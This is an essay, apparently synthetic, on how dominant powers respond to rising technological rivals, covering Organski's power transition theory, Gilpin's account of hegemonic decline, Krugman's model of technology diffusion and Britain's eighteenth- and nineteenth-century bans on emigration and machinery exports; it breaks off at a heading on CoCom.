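# How dominant powers respond to rising technological rivals, from Robert Gilpin's theory to the present

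## Dominant powers, challengers and the technology they contest

In the study of international relations, a dominant power is the state with the most power in an international system and the most influence over its rules. Writers also call it the leader or the hegemon. Britain held that position for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States has held it since the Second World War. A challenger is a state whose power is growing fast enough to threaten the leader's position, as Germany's was before 1914 and as China's is now.

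A challenger here is a state whose power is growing, whatever its intentions. It may want to overturn the leading state's arrangements, or it may benefit from them and want to keep them. DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Roundtable XII-2*, review a book by the political scientist Steve Chan, who objects to the common assumption that rising states want change and leading states do not. Chan would assess each state's aims case by case, and he judged the United States under Donald Trump's first administration to be more set on changing the international order than China was. One reviewer, Tadeusz Kugler, was unconvinced and pointed to China's naval buildup, overseas bases and conduct in the South China Sea.

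Relative decline is a fall in a state's share of total power or output, and it can happen while the state still grows. Suppose the world produces 100 units a year, of which the leader makes 40, the challenger 10 and everyone else 50. The leader's economy then grows by 2% a year, the challenger's by 7% and the rest by 3%.

| | Output at the start | Output after 20 years | Share at the start | Share after 20 years |
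|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40 | 59.4 | 40% | 31.5% |
| Challenger | 10 | 38.7 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Others | 50 | 90.3 | 50% | 47.9% |

The leader now produces almost 50 percent more than it did at the start, so its citizens may not feel any decline. But it has lost about a fifth of its share, and the challenger has grown from a quarter of the leader's size to about two-thirds. If these growth rates held, the challenger would overtake the leader in the twenty-ninth year. Growth rates seldom hold that long, so a leader has to guess whether its decline will continue. Levy notes in *Preventive War* that British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and he regards that expectation as critical to their policy of appeasement.

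### What a leader can lose

Technology helps to explain why dominant powers and their challengers grow at different rates. A leader has to invent new methods, whereas a challenger can also copy existing ones, which is usually cheaper. This spread of technology between states, called diffusion, can reduce the leader's income, military advantage and influence over rules.

A technological leader earns extra income from new products. A firm that alone knows how to make something can charge well above its cost, and the difference goes to high wages, profits and taxes at home. Once foreign firms learn to make the same thing, the price falls and production may move to wherever it is cheapest. Consumers in the leading country gain from the lower price, which offsets part of its firms' losses.

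A dominant power can lose its military advantage even if its forces are as good as ever. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, finds an early case in the Greek historian Thucydides' account of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. Power in Greece had rested on farmland and land armies, and Sparta had the best army. Then ships, trade and the money to hire crews began to matter more, and the walls around Athens protected it from much of what the Spartan army could do. Athens had a commercial elite that profited from the change. Sparta depended on enslaved farm labourers, feared that they would revolt, and could not or would not reorganise itself around sea power.

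The Greek shift was gradual, but a single project can also change the military balance in one step. One of Levy's examples is the trans-Siberian railway, which was going to let Russia send far larger forces to East Asia and contributed to Japan's decision to attack in 1904. The clearest modern example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons.

Influence over rules is harder to measure. A leader has usually done much to shape the rules by which other countries trade, lend and settle disputes, and those rules tend to suit it. Its firms also have a lot of influence over technical standards, the specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. A company whose patented method becomes part of a standard can collect fees from everyone who uses the standard. If the challenger's firms come to do the best engineering in an industry, they can get their own designs adopted as standards,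 and other governments have less reason to defer to the leader.

These losses can occur separately. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 did not reduce American manufacturers' sales, while Japanese television makers later took many sales from those manufacturers but posed no military threat.

### Five responses

A leader that sees such losses coming has five broad courses open to it:

- Innovate faster. The leader invests in research, education and industry at home, so that new products and weapons replace the ones its rivals have learned to make.
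- Deny. It withholds technology, equipment or skilled people from the rival, as the United States has done by restricting sales of advanced computer chips to China.
- Attack preventively. It uses force or sabotage now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later.
- Accommodate or retrench. Accommodation means making concessions to the challenger in the hope of satisfying it without war; retrenchment means cutting foreign commitments, or their cost, to match reduced means.
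- Enlist allies. It adds other states' forces, markets and technology to its own, so that the coalition stays ahead even if the leader alone does not.

Levy gives a similar list of ways to forestall decline without open force: covert action, building up arms, securing allies, other forms of containment and economic revitalisation. He uses the term "preventive war" only for military action, which would exclude sabotage. The term "preventive action" covers both military action and sabotage.

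Governments usually combine several of these responses, and one choice affects the others. A ban on selling machines to a rival does little if an ally sells the same machines, so denial tends to need allies' cooperation. Denial also costs the leader's own firms sales that would have paid for research. Levy argues that a state has less reason to attack when it has good alternatives, such as new allies or a reviving economy. He adds that a rapid shift in power makes an attack more likely because it leaves less time for those alternatives to work.

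A dominant power may also do nothing because it has not noticed a challenger. Duan's *Power transition in process* asks why dominant powers so often fail to stop a challenger from emerging, and begins with the difficulty of telling which state it will be. A rising state that understands its position has good reason to be agreeable while it is weak.

Pre-emption responds to an attack believed to be imminent, while prevention responds to a threat that may develop later. A government that bombs an enemy's airfields because it believes the aircraft will take off tomorrow is pre-empting, to gain the advantage of striking first. Israel acted preventively when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, since no Iraqi nuclear attack was imminent and Israel wanted to keep Iraq from acquiring the means to make one. In Levy's account, leaders who pre-empt do not want a war but think they have no choice,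 while leaders who act preventively accept a war now to avoid the risk of a worse one later. Leaders who choose preventive war may still prefer the other side to appear responsible. Levy writes that German leaders in 1914 wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

### Organski's power transition theory

The best-known theory of what happens when a challenger catches up with a dominant power comes from the political scientist A. F. K. Organski's 1958 book *World Politics*. Organski argued that rough equality between the two makes war more likely. Many of his contemporaries believed that a balance of power keeps the peace, because neither of two equally strong states can be confident of winning.

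Organski pictured the states of the world as a hierarchy. The dominant power sits at the top and maintains an order that benefits itself and the states satisfied with it. While the leader is far stronger than anyone else, a state that dislikes the order cannot hope to change it by force, and the leader has no need to fight. Industrialisation upsets this arrangement, because a populous country that industrialises late can gain on the leader within a few decades. The risk of a major war rises when such a country nears parity with the leader and is also dissatisfied with the order. In Organski's account, transitions can therefore be peaceful. The United States, on this reasoning, overtook Britain without a war because it was broadly content with the order Britain had built.

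Later researchers in Organski's tradition define parity as beginning when the challenger has 80% of the leader's power. In the numerical example above, the challenger would reach 80% in the twenty-fifth year and overtake the leader less than five years later.

Researchers often measure power by total economic output, or by an index that combines population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and numbers of soldiers. Levy objects that such an index misses sudden changes in power. It would not have properly captured the Russian railway of 1904 or the Iraqi nuclear programme, though both arguably gave other states a motive to attack. This is a serious gap for the study of technology, since a new weapon or industrial process can matter long before it affects a country's steel output.

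Dissatisfaction is even harder to measure. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, concedes that its researchers have not fully worked out how to do it. This weakness matters because if the only evidence that a rising state was satisfied is that it did not go to war, the theory cannot be proved wrong.

Its supporters have also made claims of different strength. Organski and his student Jacek Kugler argued in 1980 that wars between the leading contenders occur only when there is a power transition. Steve Chan lists numerous wars between great powers that broke out without one, and Levy, in his roundtable contribution, agrees that the claim is wrong. He adds that a transition could still make war much more likely without being necessary for it. Tadeusz Kugler defends only this weaker claim, that a major war is most likely when there is a transition.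 Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, point out that Organski foresaw China's rise in 1958 but was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States, the case that now attracts most attention.

### Who starts the war

In Organski's original version, the challenger attacks before it has caught up, to speed its rise and remake the order to its own advantage. Levy notes that Organski based this on a handful of cases from the 1930s. When Organski and Jacek Kugler examined the evidence more thoroughly, they concluded that the challenger starts the war only after it has passed the leader. By 2000, other researchers in the same tradition were reporting that war becomes more likely before the challenger overtakes the leader and less likely afterwards. Levy considers the timing unresolved.

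The timing matters because it affects which side has a reason to fight. A challenger that attacks while it is weaker will probably lose, and if it waits a few years it will be stronger and can bargain for more. Organski himself wrote that an early attack would be foolish. The leader, by contrast, has a better chance of winning now than it will have later. So if war comes before the challenger overtakes the leader, the leader is more likely to have started it, which is the preventive account of war. This account rests on the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength, so a bargain made today may not hold.

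Some of Organski's successors replied that a preventive war would defeat the leader's purpose, since it would break the leader's own rules and might split its allies. Levy disagrees, arguing that allies who are content with the existing order should worry more about a new power imposing a different one than about a broken rule. He doubts that such concerns hold leaders back, and says researchers should find out by studying what leaders and their allies said to each other when they faced a rising challenger.

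Can and Chan (2022), in *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition?*, describe the same disagreement over the United States and China. One camp expects the established power to strike to halt the transition, while the other expects the rising power to move first. They would watch for different warning signs and would probably give opposite advice about which government most needs restraining.

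It may be a mistake to blame only one side. Levy treats a challenger's attack and a leader's preventive war as two ways the same shift in power can end in fighting. Gilpin, whose theory of how leading states rise and fall is closely related to Organski's, says his theory does not depend on which side is responsible, and that the question often has no clear answer. Most historians treat an Athenian decree against the city of Megara as the event that brought on the war with Sparta, but one could as easily call it the first act in a war that Sparta and its allies had already begun.

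Leaders' beliefs about the balance of power also matter more than the actual balance. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, traces the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their power is declining and their fear of what will follow. Gilpin notes that Athenian power may already have passed its peak by the time Sparta went to war. The Spartans acted on their belief that it was still growing.

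### What leaders do, and what works

War is the most visible way dominant powers respond when a rival gains on them, and therefore the easiest to over-count. Lopez and Johnson (2017), in *The Determinants of War in International Relations*, put the frequency of war at about one in 14,000 pairs of states per year. War is presumably far more likely between great powers in the middle of a power transition, but a history that covered only wars would still omit most of what dominant powers have tried, including bans, subsidies, treaties and withdrawals.

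Whether a response works depends on what the leader wanted. Britain's concessions to the United States around 1900 helped avoid a war but did nothing to slow American growth, so they succeeded if Britain wanted peace but not if it wanted to stay ahead. Destroying a reactor may achieve little if, as Levy warns, the other state can rebuild within a few years. Judging any response also requires estimating how the rival would have fared without it, which is especially difficult with technology because rivals often invent for themselves what they cannot buy.

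## Gilpin's theory, 1968 to 1981: how technology spreads and what a declining leader can do

Robert Gilpin, who began teaching at Princeton University in 1962, first wrote about nuclear weapons policy. He then examined technological leadership from the perspective of a country that lacked it. *France in the Age of the Scientific State* (1968) describes how President Charles de Gaulle's government was trying to close a scientific and industrial gap with the United States.

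### The leader's own investment abroad

American companies were expanding in Western Europe during those years, and de Gaulle tried to resist them. *The challenge to US hegemony and the "Gilpin Dilemma"* (Schutte, 2021) argues that he failed because West Germany preferred American military protection to joining him and because the upheavals of May 1968 weakened him at home. Much of the literature of the time held that large firms were escaping government control altogether. The economist Raymond Vernon expected them to become increasingly detached from their home countries.

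In *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975), Gilpin argued the reverse, that American firms could spread around the world because American power kept the world economy open. Benjamin Cohen, the economist who commissioned the book, recalls in *Robert Gilpin and International Relations* (ed. Danspeckgruber, 2012) that he had to reject Gilpin's first manuscript because it had so little to do with foreign investment. The version Gilpin then wrote adopted the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's idea that an open world economy needs one state strong enough to manage it. Kindleberger saw this management as a costly service to everyone, but Gilpin stressed that the leading state provides it for its own benefit and may use threats to make others share the cost.

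Gilpin argued that the firms would first add to the American power they depended on and later erode it. An American company that builds a factory abroad brings profits and influence to the United States. It also takes capital, machinery and know-how to the host country, whose firms can learn from the factory and eventually compete. Meanwhile, the leading country gets used to living on its financial privileges, consumes more and invests less in production at home. On this account, the leader's own firms take much of its technology to its rivals.

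Gilpin held that foreign factories can turn a host country into a challenger only if its central government is strong enough to change the terms on which foreign firms invest. Schutte cites Mexico as a country that lacked such a government. American firms moved simple assembly work to northern Mexico, but the country did not become a technological rival. In his view, de Gaulle's France had the political will but too small a market, while China has had both the will and a large enough market.

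Writing in 1976, Gilpin saw three possible futures for what he called a declining core economy:

- Protectionism. The leader shields its home market from foreign competitors.
- Regional blocs. The world economy breaks up into groups of countries, each with its own centre and its own dependent periphery.
- Rejuvenation. A new wave of innovation restores the leader, which redirects capital from abroad into modern infrastructure and leading sectors at home. A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry thought to give its first home economy an outsized advantage.

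Only rejuvenation would solve the problem, and Gilpin doubted that it would happen. He thought it would take more political will than the United States was likely to find. He also thought American companies had already expanded abroad enough to hinder it, presumably because firms earning good returns on existing products in foreign markets had less reason to risk money on new industries at home. Schutte considers Gilpin too pessimistic, given the American recovery of the 1980s.

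### From expansion to decline

In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) turned these ideas into a general account of how leading states rise and decline, with examples from ancient Greece to the 1970s. He called it a framework for thinking and did not claim to have tested it. He drew its reasoning from economics, assuming that statesmen behave roughly as if they calculated marginal costs, though he did not believe that they actually do.

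A state expands as long as it expects the next gain to exceed its cost. Empires expanded mostly by conquest, while modern leading states have expanded mostly through trade and investment. The first gains cost little because the state has an advantage over its neighbours, often in technology. Later gains cost more, and expansion stops when the cost of the next gain equals its benefit. Gilpin called this an equilibrium, meaning that no powerful state expects to profit from trying to change the system. Other states may still dislike the system, but changing it would cost too much.

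The equilibrium does not last, because the leader's cost of keeping its position tends to grow faster than its income. Gilpin divided national income into protection (mainly military spending), consumption and productive investment. For example, a country might spend 8% of its income on protection, 72% on consumption and 20% on investment. If protection rises to 12% and consumption to 76%, only 12% remains for investment, and the economy that funds all three grows more slowly.

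Protection becomes more expensive because the best weapons rise in price, rivals grow stronger, and allies contribute less than their share, knowing the leader will defend the system anyway. Gilpin cites an estimate by the political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout that Britain's military spending in the 1860s, adjusted for inflation, came to about 1 to 2% of what the United States spent each year in the 1950s and early 1960s. The United States first covered its foreign costs from its trade surplus and gold reserves. In the 1960s it relied increasingly on printing dollars, which allied governments agreed to hold, and this eventually caused inflation.

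Consumption rises because people in a rich society expect more, both privately and from the state. Gilpin added that mature economies shift towards services, where productivity grows more slowly, and that prosperous people come to regard their position as natural and will neither make concessions nor pay to defend it. This last point is the weakest, and Gilpin himself warned against taking at face value the complaints about moral decay that appear in every declining society.

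Gilpin's best illustration of the whole process is the seventeenth-century Netherlands, then Europe's financial and industrial leader. As its enemies multiplied, the Dutch Republic taxed land to pay for fleets and armies. The taxes raised food prices, so workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became too expensive to compete abroad. Britain overtook the Republic, though the Dutch did not become poorer in absolute terms.

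Gilpin conceded that military spending had been taking a smaller share of income in the modern world than in the past, and that Britain and the United States had spent relatively less on their dominance than earlier leaders did. This evidence counts against his argument about rising protection costs. Those costs may explain the decline of Rome better than that of a modern industrial state, for which the spread of technology matters more.

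### How technology reaches the challenger

Gilpin thought that the diffusion of technology especially favoured states on the edge of the international system. In earlier periods a society could often adopt a new weapon without much economic development. Mongol horsemen learned metalworking from the Chinese and then conquered them. In the modern world a country needs industry and trained scientists before it can copy advanced weapons, so diffusion depends more on trade, foreign investment and technology transfer.

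Countries that start late have what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantages of backwardness. They save on research, can choose the methods that have worked best elsewhere, and have lower costs because their living standards are lower. The leader's old equipment and established interests make it slow to adopt better methods, even ones it invented. Gilpin borrowed a further point from Leon Trotsky, who observed that a late starter need not repeat the leader's history, as when people go straight from bows to rifles.

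Backwardness is not always an advantage, though. Medieval Muslim empires never made much use of artillery, and the rulers of premodern Japan kept advanced weapons out because they feared arming the lower orders. Gilpin admitted he could not explain why some societies learn so much better than others. This is a large gap in the theory, because he could say that the leader's techniques would spread but not which country would make the most of them.

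The leader can also fall behind by missing the next group of inventions. Important innovations tend to come in clusters, and the clusters have moved from country to country. Britain led in steam power, iron and textiles; Germany rose with electrical goods, steel and chemicals; and the United States led in cars, electronics and petrochemicals. In 1981 many economists feared that innovation had stalled. Gilpin predicted that whichever economy broke out of the stagnation would become the next global power.

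These changes shift power, but the rules, borders and spheres of influence stay as they were. Gilpin called this a disequilibrium. The leader has more trouble paying for its commitments, and the challenger now expects to gain more than it would lose by changing the system. Gilpin thought this process had sped up. The Byzantine and Chinese empires each lasted about a thousand years and British dominance about a century, while American dominance was under severe strain after a few decades. He thought American dominance had come under strain sooner than British dominance partly because American technology had reached competitors so quickly.

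### Hegemonic war

If the leader cannot restore the balance by other means, Gilpin expected a hegemonic war, meaning one that decides which state or states will dominate the system. Such a war draws in nearly every state, and they fight it with almost unlimited means. The winner then redraws borders and rewrites rules to match the new distribution of power. The states that do best may be ones that stayed out of the early fighting, because the main contenders exhaust each other.

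Gilpin named three conditions that tend to come before a hegemonic war. First, states run out of empty territory and new markets to expand into, so one state's gain is increasingly another's loss. Second, at least one great power comes to believe that its position will worsen with time. Third, the people who set events in motion lose control of them.

Gilpin thought peaceful change was possible, but easier within a system than when leadership of the system is at stake. In the 1970s the oil-exporting countries took control of the world oil market from Western companies, and the United States tolerated the loss. Two of the main exporters were American allies, and none of the exporters was trying to replace the United States as leader. He knew of no dominant power that had willingly handed control of a whole system to a rising state to avoid war.

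These generalisations rest on few wars, and Gilpin did not always count them the same way. His 1981 list for modern Europe includes the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and both world wars. In his 1988 essay he named only three, leaving out the wars of Louis XIV and treating the Second World War as a continuation of the First. Three to five cases are too few to show how likely a hegemonic war is, and Gilpin acknowledged that his theory cannot forecast when one will come, who will start it or what will follow.

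### What a declining leader can do

A leader in this position can raise more resources or reduce its costs. Gilpin expected governments to do some of both, and he saw a danger in each.

| Response | Gilpin's example | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes or demand tribute | The French monarchy's taxes to meet the British challenge; Athens's demands on its allies | Revolt, and less money for investment |
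| Use inflation or manipulate the terms of trade | A common resort of governments that cannot raise taxes | Hardship, and strong resistance over time |
| Innovate and use resources better | Imperial China, which stayed ahead of invaders for centuries | Vested interests block reform, so it seldom happens |
| Fight a preventive war | Sparta against Athens | Leaders lose control of the war |
| Expand to a cheaper line of defence | The later Roman Empire | New commitments that cost more than they save |
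| Withdraw from exposed positions | Byzantium's retreat from its western provinces | Rivals and allies both see weakness |
| Share the burden with allies | Rome's settlement of the Goths inside its borders | The ally costs too much, grows strong and changes sides |
| Appease the challenger | British concessions to the United States before 1914 | The challenger asks for more |

Gilpin preferred innovation, the only response on the list that increases what a country has without taking it from someone else, and he pointed to states that had managed it repeatedly. Venice shifted money between defence and investment for centuries as its needs changed. Revolutionary France found new strength by calling on all men to fight while its rivals still relied on small professional armies. But reform gets harder as a society ages. Slow growth makes people fight over shares of income, and the resulting pessimism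 discourages the investment that would restore growth.

Gilpin claimed that when leaders have seen a choice between decline and preventive war, they have mostly chosen war. He supported this with the case of Sparta but did not count how often declining states had chosen something else.

Gilpin listed several risks in using alliances to add strength at low cost. The larger partner tends to overpay, as he thought the United States had done in NATO. Each new member reduces the benefit to the others and makes defection more likely. A small ally can drag its protector into quarrels with other states. An alliance can also spread technology, as when the Goths learned Roman military methods and then used them against Rome.

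Appeasement had been in disrepute since the Munich conference of 1938, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Gilpin thought this general rejection was mistaken. He saw the difficulty as one of timing. A leader under no pressure has little reason to concede anything. Once the challenger is strong enough to apply pressure, it wants more than would have satisfied it earlier, and the leader fears that any concession will look like surrender. Following the historian E. H. Carr, Gilpin applied this to Germany, which received few concessions while it was disarmed and far too many later. He thought retrenchment in general was risky and rare, though he judged that Britain had managed it rather successfully before 1914.

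Gilpin thought the United States tried both approaches during the 1970s. It pulled back from Southeast Asia, accepted the Soviet Union as an equal in nuclear weapons and improved relations with China to help contain Soviet power. At the same time, it pressed its allies to spend more on defence. On 15 August 1971 it announced a new foreign economic policy, which forced changes to trade and monetary rules in favour of American producers.

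Gilpin did not include withholding technology from rivals among a declining leader's possible responses, although the United States and its allies were restricting sales of advanced equipment to the Soviet Union when he wrote. Earlier in the book, in his discussion of diffusion, he argued that such attempts can at best slow the spread of technology and fail in the long run, whether the technology is a weapon, such as nuclear arms, or a productive machine, such as the spinning jenny or the computer. He thought this especially true of modern technology because it rests on scientific knowledge that anyone can obtain.

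### Krugman's model of diffusion

How much a leader gains from slowing the spread of its technology depends on how fast it invents. Paul Krugman set out this relationship in a 1979 article, *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*. His model draws on Vernon's idea of the product cycle, which Gilpin also used. In this cycle, a rich country invents a good and is the first to make it, and production later moves to poorer countries.

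Krugman's model has two regions, an innovating North and a South that makes only goods it has learned from the North. Each year the North invents new goods equal to a fraction i of all existing goods, and the South learns to make a fraction t of the goods that only the North could make before. The North has L_N workers and the South has L_S, and one worker makes the same amount of any good.

In an example where i = 4% and t = 2%, there are at first 200 goods that only the North can make and 100 that the South can make. In the first year the North invents 12 new goods, which is 4% of 300, and the South learns to make 4 old ones, which is 2% of 200. The North's exclusive goods rise by 8 and the South's goods by 4, so both groups grow by 4% and the ratio between them stays at two to one. In the long run the ratio always settles at i/t.

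This ratio sets wages. The more exclusive goods the North has, the more thinly its workers are spread over them, and the scarcer and dearer each one is. Northern workers therefore earn more than Southern workers doing equally productive work. In the long run the ratio of Northern to Southern wages is

w_N / w_S = [(i/t)(L_S/L_N)]^(1−θ)

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how readily buyers replace one good with another. If θ is close to 1, buyers switch easily and exclusive goods earn little extra. The formula holds as long as the result is at least 1. Below that point the North would start making old goods too, and wages would be equal.

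With equal workforces and θ = 0.5, the ratio of Northern to Southern wages is the square root of i/t. If the innovation rate i is 4% and the transfer rate t is 2%, Northern wages are about 1.41 times Southern wages. If transfer speeds up to 4%, the ratio falls to 1 and the premium disappears, even though the North is inventing as fast as before. The decline is gradual, with about half of the change in the mix of goods taking nearly nine years.

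The North can restore its wage ratio of 1.41 to the South by doubling the innovation rate, i, to 8% or by halving the technology transfer rate, t, to 2%. The two changes have very different effects on living standards. Halving t eventually lets Northern workers buy about 14% more than they otherwise could, and Southern workers about 20% less. Doubling i makes real wages grow faster in both regions, because everyone buys the new goods. Southern workers then fall behind Northern workers but are still better off than they would have been.

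In this example, denial also helps even the leader only up to a point. Northern workers gain as t falls to about 0.7%, but below that the South can make so few goods that the North loses more from having fewer cheap imports than it gains from its exclusive products.

In Krugman's model, slowing diffusion is enough to help the leader, provided that it stays slow, so Gilpin's objection that denial can do no more than this is not decisive. If transfer later returns to its old rate, the premium fades again, and the leader has gained only some time. The model also treats i and t as independent, which they may not be. Foreign sales help pay for research, so a ban that halves t might also reduce i. If it halved both, the wage ratio would not improve and both regions would grow more slowly.

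A wage premium also does not guarantee greater power. If the South has four times as many workers as the North, an innovation rate of 4% and a transfer rate of 2% give Northern workers 2.83 times the Southern wage. But the South's total income is about 41% larger, and a government can tax total income to build an army. A populous challenger can therefore overtake the leader in total output while its people are still much poorer. The model contains no governments or weapons, so it cannot show whether the leader would accept being overtaken.

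### The Soviet Union as a test

In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin identified the Soviet Union as the rising challenger and the one state that might replace the United States. He thought economic competition from Japan and Western Europe was dangerous mainly because it left America less able to meet the Soviet military challenge. He also noted that the Soviet economy was far smaller than the American one and sluggish in growth and technology, and that the country's neighbours were gaining strength. He suggested that the Soviet Union might later have a harder time adjusting than the United States.

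The Soviet Union gave up control of Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke apart in 1991, without a war against the United States. According to the political scientist William Wohlforth, most scholars thought these events contradicted realism, the school of thought, shared by Gilpin, that explains world politics by competition for power among states.

Kirshner (2014), in *Gilpin approaches War and Change*, applies this criticism to Gilpin. He admires Gilpin's book but thinks its general theory grew out of late-1970s worries about American decline, and that those worries were wrong. He writes that the logic of the main chapters led to hegemonic war, and that no such war came. Gilpin ended the book with cautious optimism, but Kirshner thinks this ending doesn't fit what comes before it.

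Kirshner quotes Gilpin's remark that "it has always been thus and always will be" as a sign of determinism. But in the same sentence Gilpin added that the cycle will go on until people either destroy themselves or find an effective way to make changes peacefully. He left room for another outcome, although he gave little reason to expect it soon.

Wohlforth defended Gilpin in a 2011 article, *Gilpinian Realism and International Relations*. He granted that Gilpin had misjudged which superpower was in steep decline, and had not considered the case that followed, in which the challenger was already weaker and then declined. But he thought readers who had known the true state of the Soviet economy would have found good reasons in Gilpin's book to expect a peaceful outcome. Gilpin treated war as one of several means of adjustment, and held that nuclear weapons had made war more destructive while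 territory had lost much of its economic value. On those assumptions, a weakening Soviet Union would do better to make concessions than to fight. Wohlforth complained more broadly that scholars had paid too much attention to Kenneth Waltz, a realist who stressed the stability of a world with two superpowers, and so were badly prepared for its end.

Wohlforth's *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (2014) describes Gilpin as claiming that if power shifts, the existing order becomes unstable and a major war may follow. This reading is fair, but it makes Gilpin's claim hard to refute, since both war and peace would be consistent with it.

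The Soviet case is a weak test of Gilpin's main prediction. He expected a hegemonic war when a challenger keeps gaining and the leader cannot adjust. The Soviet Union stopped gaining before it came close to the United States in total output, so the situation he feared never arose. His forecast about the Soviet Union was wrong because he took its military strength as a sign of a rising power while its economy was falling behind.

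The case is stronger evidence against his claim about what declining states do. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union was a dominant power in decline, at least within its own bloc. Gilpin had written that such states mostly fight and seldom retrench voluntarily, and he had warned that Soviet leaders might react powerfully and defensively to pressure from outside and from the country's non-Russian peoples. Instead they tried reform at home and withdrew abroad. Both responses are on Gilpin's list, so his list was more accurate than his view of which responses governments choose.

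### Gilpin on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons may also explain why the Cold War ended peacefully, in which case Gilpin's theory could still hold for earlier periods. Gilpin accepted part of this explanation, writing in 1981 that nuclear weapons had made deterring another great war the main purpose of military power, and that they protected even a small state that had them from conquest. They had also weakened the link between industry and military standing, because a relatively backward country could build them.

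Gilpin did not think that nuclear weapons had ended the problem. If both sides are too frightened to start a nuclear war, a challenger may be able to take what it wants in small steps, none of which the leader would fight a nuclear war to prevent. Gilpin thought that deterrence might do more to stop a dominant power from defending its position than to stop a rising one from attacking it. Diplomacy could also become harder, because governments used to compromise partly because they expected a deadlock to end in war. With war less likely, they might feel less need to settle.

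In 1988 Gilpin argued that leaders had seldom if ever knowingly begun a hegemonic war. They had begun smaller wars that grew, and he thought this could still happen despite nuclear weapons. In his view, peace depended on the choices governments continued to make, and a new technology could upset it. He took the hopes and fears about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles, as evidence that each superpower worried about a breakthrough by the other. He also thought a declining superpower might conceivably become desperate enough to threaten nuclear war to hold off its enemies.

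## Attempts to keep technology from rivals: Britain's machinery bans and the Cold War embargo

Gilpin's list of responses to decline does not include denying technology to rivals, but historians and political scientists studied such attempts in detail between the 1970s and the 1990s. David Jeremy and John Harris examined the laws Britain used to try to keep skilled workers and machines at home during the Industrial Revolution, mainly to protect its commercial lead. Michael Mastanduno examined the embargo that the United States and its allies maintained against the Soviet bloc from 1949, mainly to protect their military lead.

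### British laws on emigration and machinery

In 1719, after the financier John Law had recruited British craftsmen for France, Parliament made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad. A worker who stayed abroad after an official warning could lose his property in Britain. France still went on recruiting, as Harris describes in *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* (1998). One of its agents was John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings. Holker spent decades collecting English tools and samples for the French government and persuading English workmen to move to France, according to *On Early Technology Transfer* by ERIH, a network of industrial heritage sites.

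Parliament responded with more laws. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists acts of 1774 and 1781 on textile equipment, and acts of 1785 and 1786 that extended the bans to the metal trades and to equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament also made it an offence to recruit coal miners for work abroad.

Losing a skilled worker often mattered more than losing a drawing. Harris, in *Essays in Industry and Technology in the Eighteenth Century*, traces much of Britain's industrial lead to new methods of using coal. These methods relied on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. A furnaceman, for instance, judged by eye when the metal was ready. By the mid-eighteenth century, Sheffield steelmakers were melting steel in clay crucibles. The French metallurgist Gabriel Jars saw and described the process in the 1760s, but French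 firms had little success with it until an English steelmaker, James Jackson, settled near Saint-Étienne after 1814.

The standard example is Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. He sailed for New York in 1789, reportedly passing as a farm worker and carrying no drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had already bought American copies of Arkwright's machines but could not get them to work properly. Slater built new ones with local craftsmen, and Brown's firm was spinning cotton by water power at the end of 1790.

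Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the Americans were about nineteen years behind. The laws do not explain all of that delay. The War of Independence took up eight of those years, and Americans could buy British cloth cheaply. According to Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, the timing of the transfer to Philadelphia depended on markets and technical limits as well as on attempts to help or hinder it. From the 1780s, American manufacturing societies were encouraging skilled workers to immigrate, according to *Economic Independence*. Nobody has a good estimate of how much sooner the machines would have spread without the bans.

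The British government had few means of enforcing its bans. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools, wrote to his mother in 1817 that customs officers there had asked how he got out of England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line of verse to the effect that whoever imposes an oath is responsible for it. Jeremy found few documented cases of such perjury, though people who lied successfully had little reason to leave a record. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an online summary of Jeremy's article, adds that exporters loaded banned machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

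### Repeal

In 1824 Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely. It kept the export ban on many machines, though the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, considered applications to export them. The policy was inconsistent, because a foreign manufacturer could buy English steam engines and machine tools and hire English mechanics to build the spinning machines whose export was banned. Machine tools had become more important by then because they could accurately shape parts that craftsmen had once shaped by hand.

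Smugglers could also easily evade the ban by exporting machines in pieces, according to an August 1843 speech in the House of Commons reported in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Customs officers could seize only the pieces they found, which were worthless without the rest, so the owners bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them. Hansard also records a speaker in the House of Lords citing a witness who said he could export Edinburgh Castle this way.

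The ban also hurt British machine makers. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that many industrialists opposed it because it reduced their sales and encouraged other countries to develop their own machinery. One emigrant who helped them was William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic who began building textile machines in what is now Belgium around 1799. His family's company became one of Europe's largest engineering firms. Parliament repealed the ban in August 1843, with very little opposition.

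Britain had been the main source of the new textile machinery for decades and could restrict exports without any foreign government's help. Still, Jeremy judges that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials responsible for it.

### How CoCom worked

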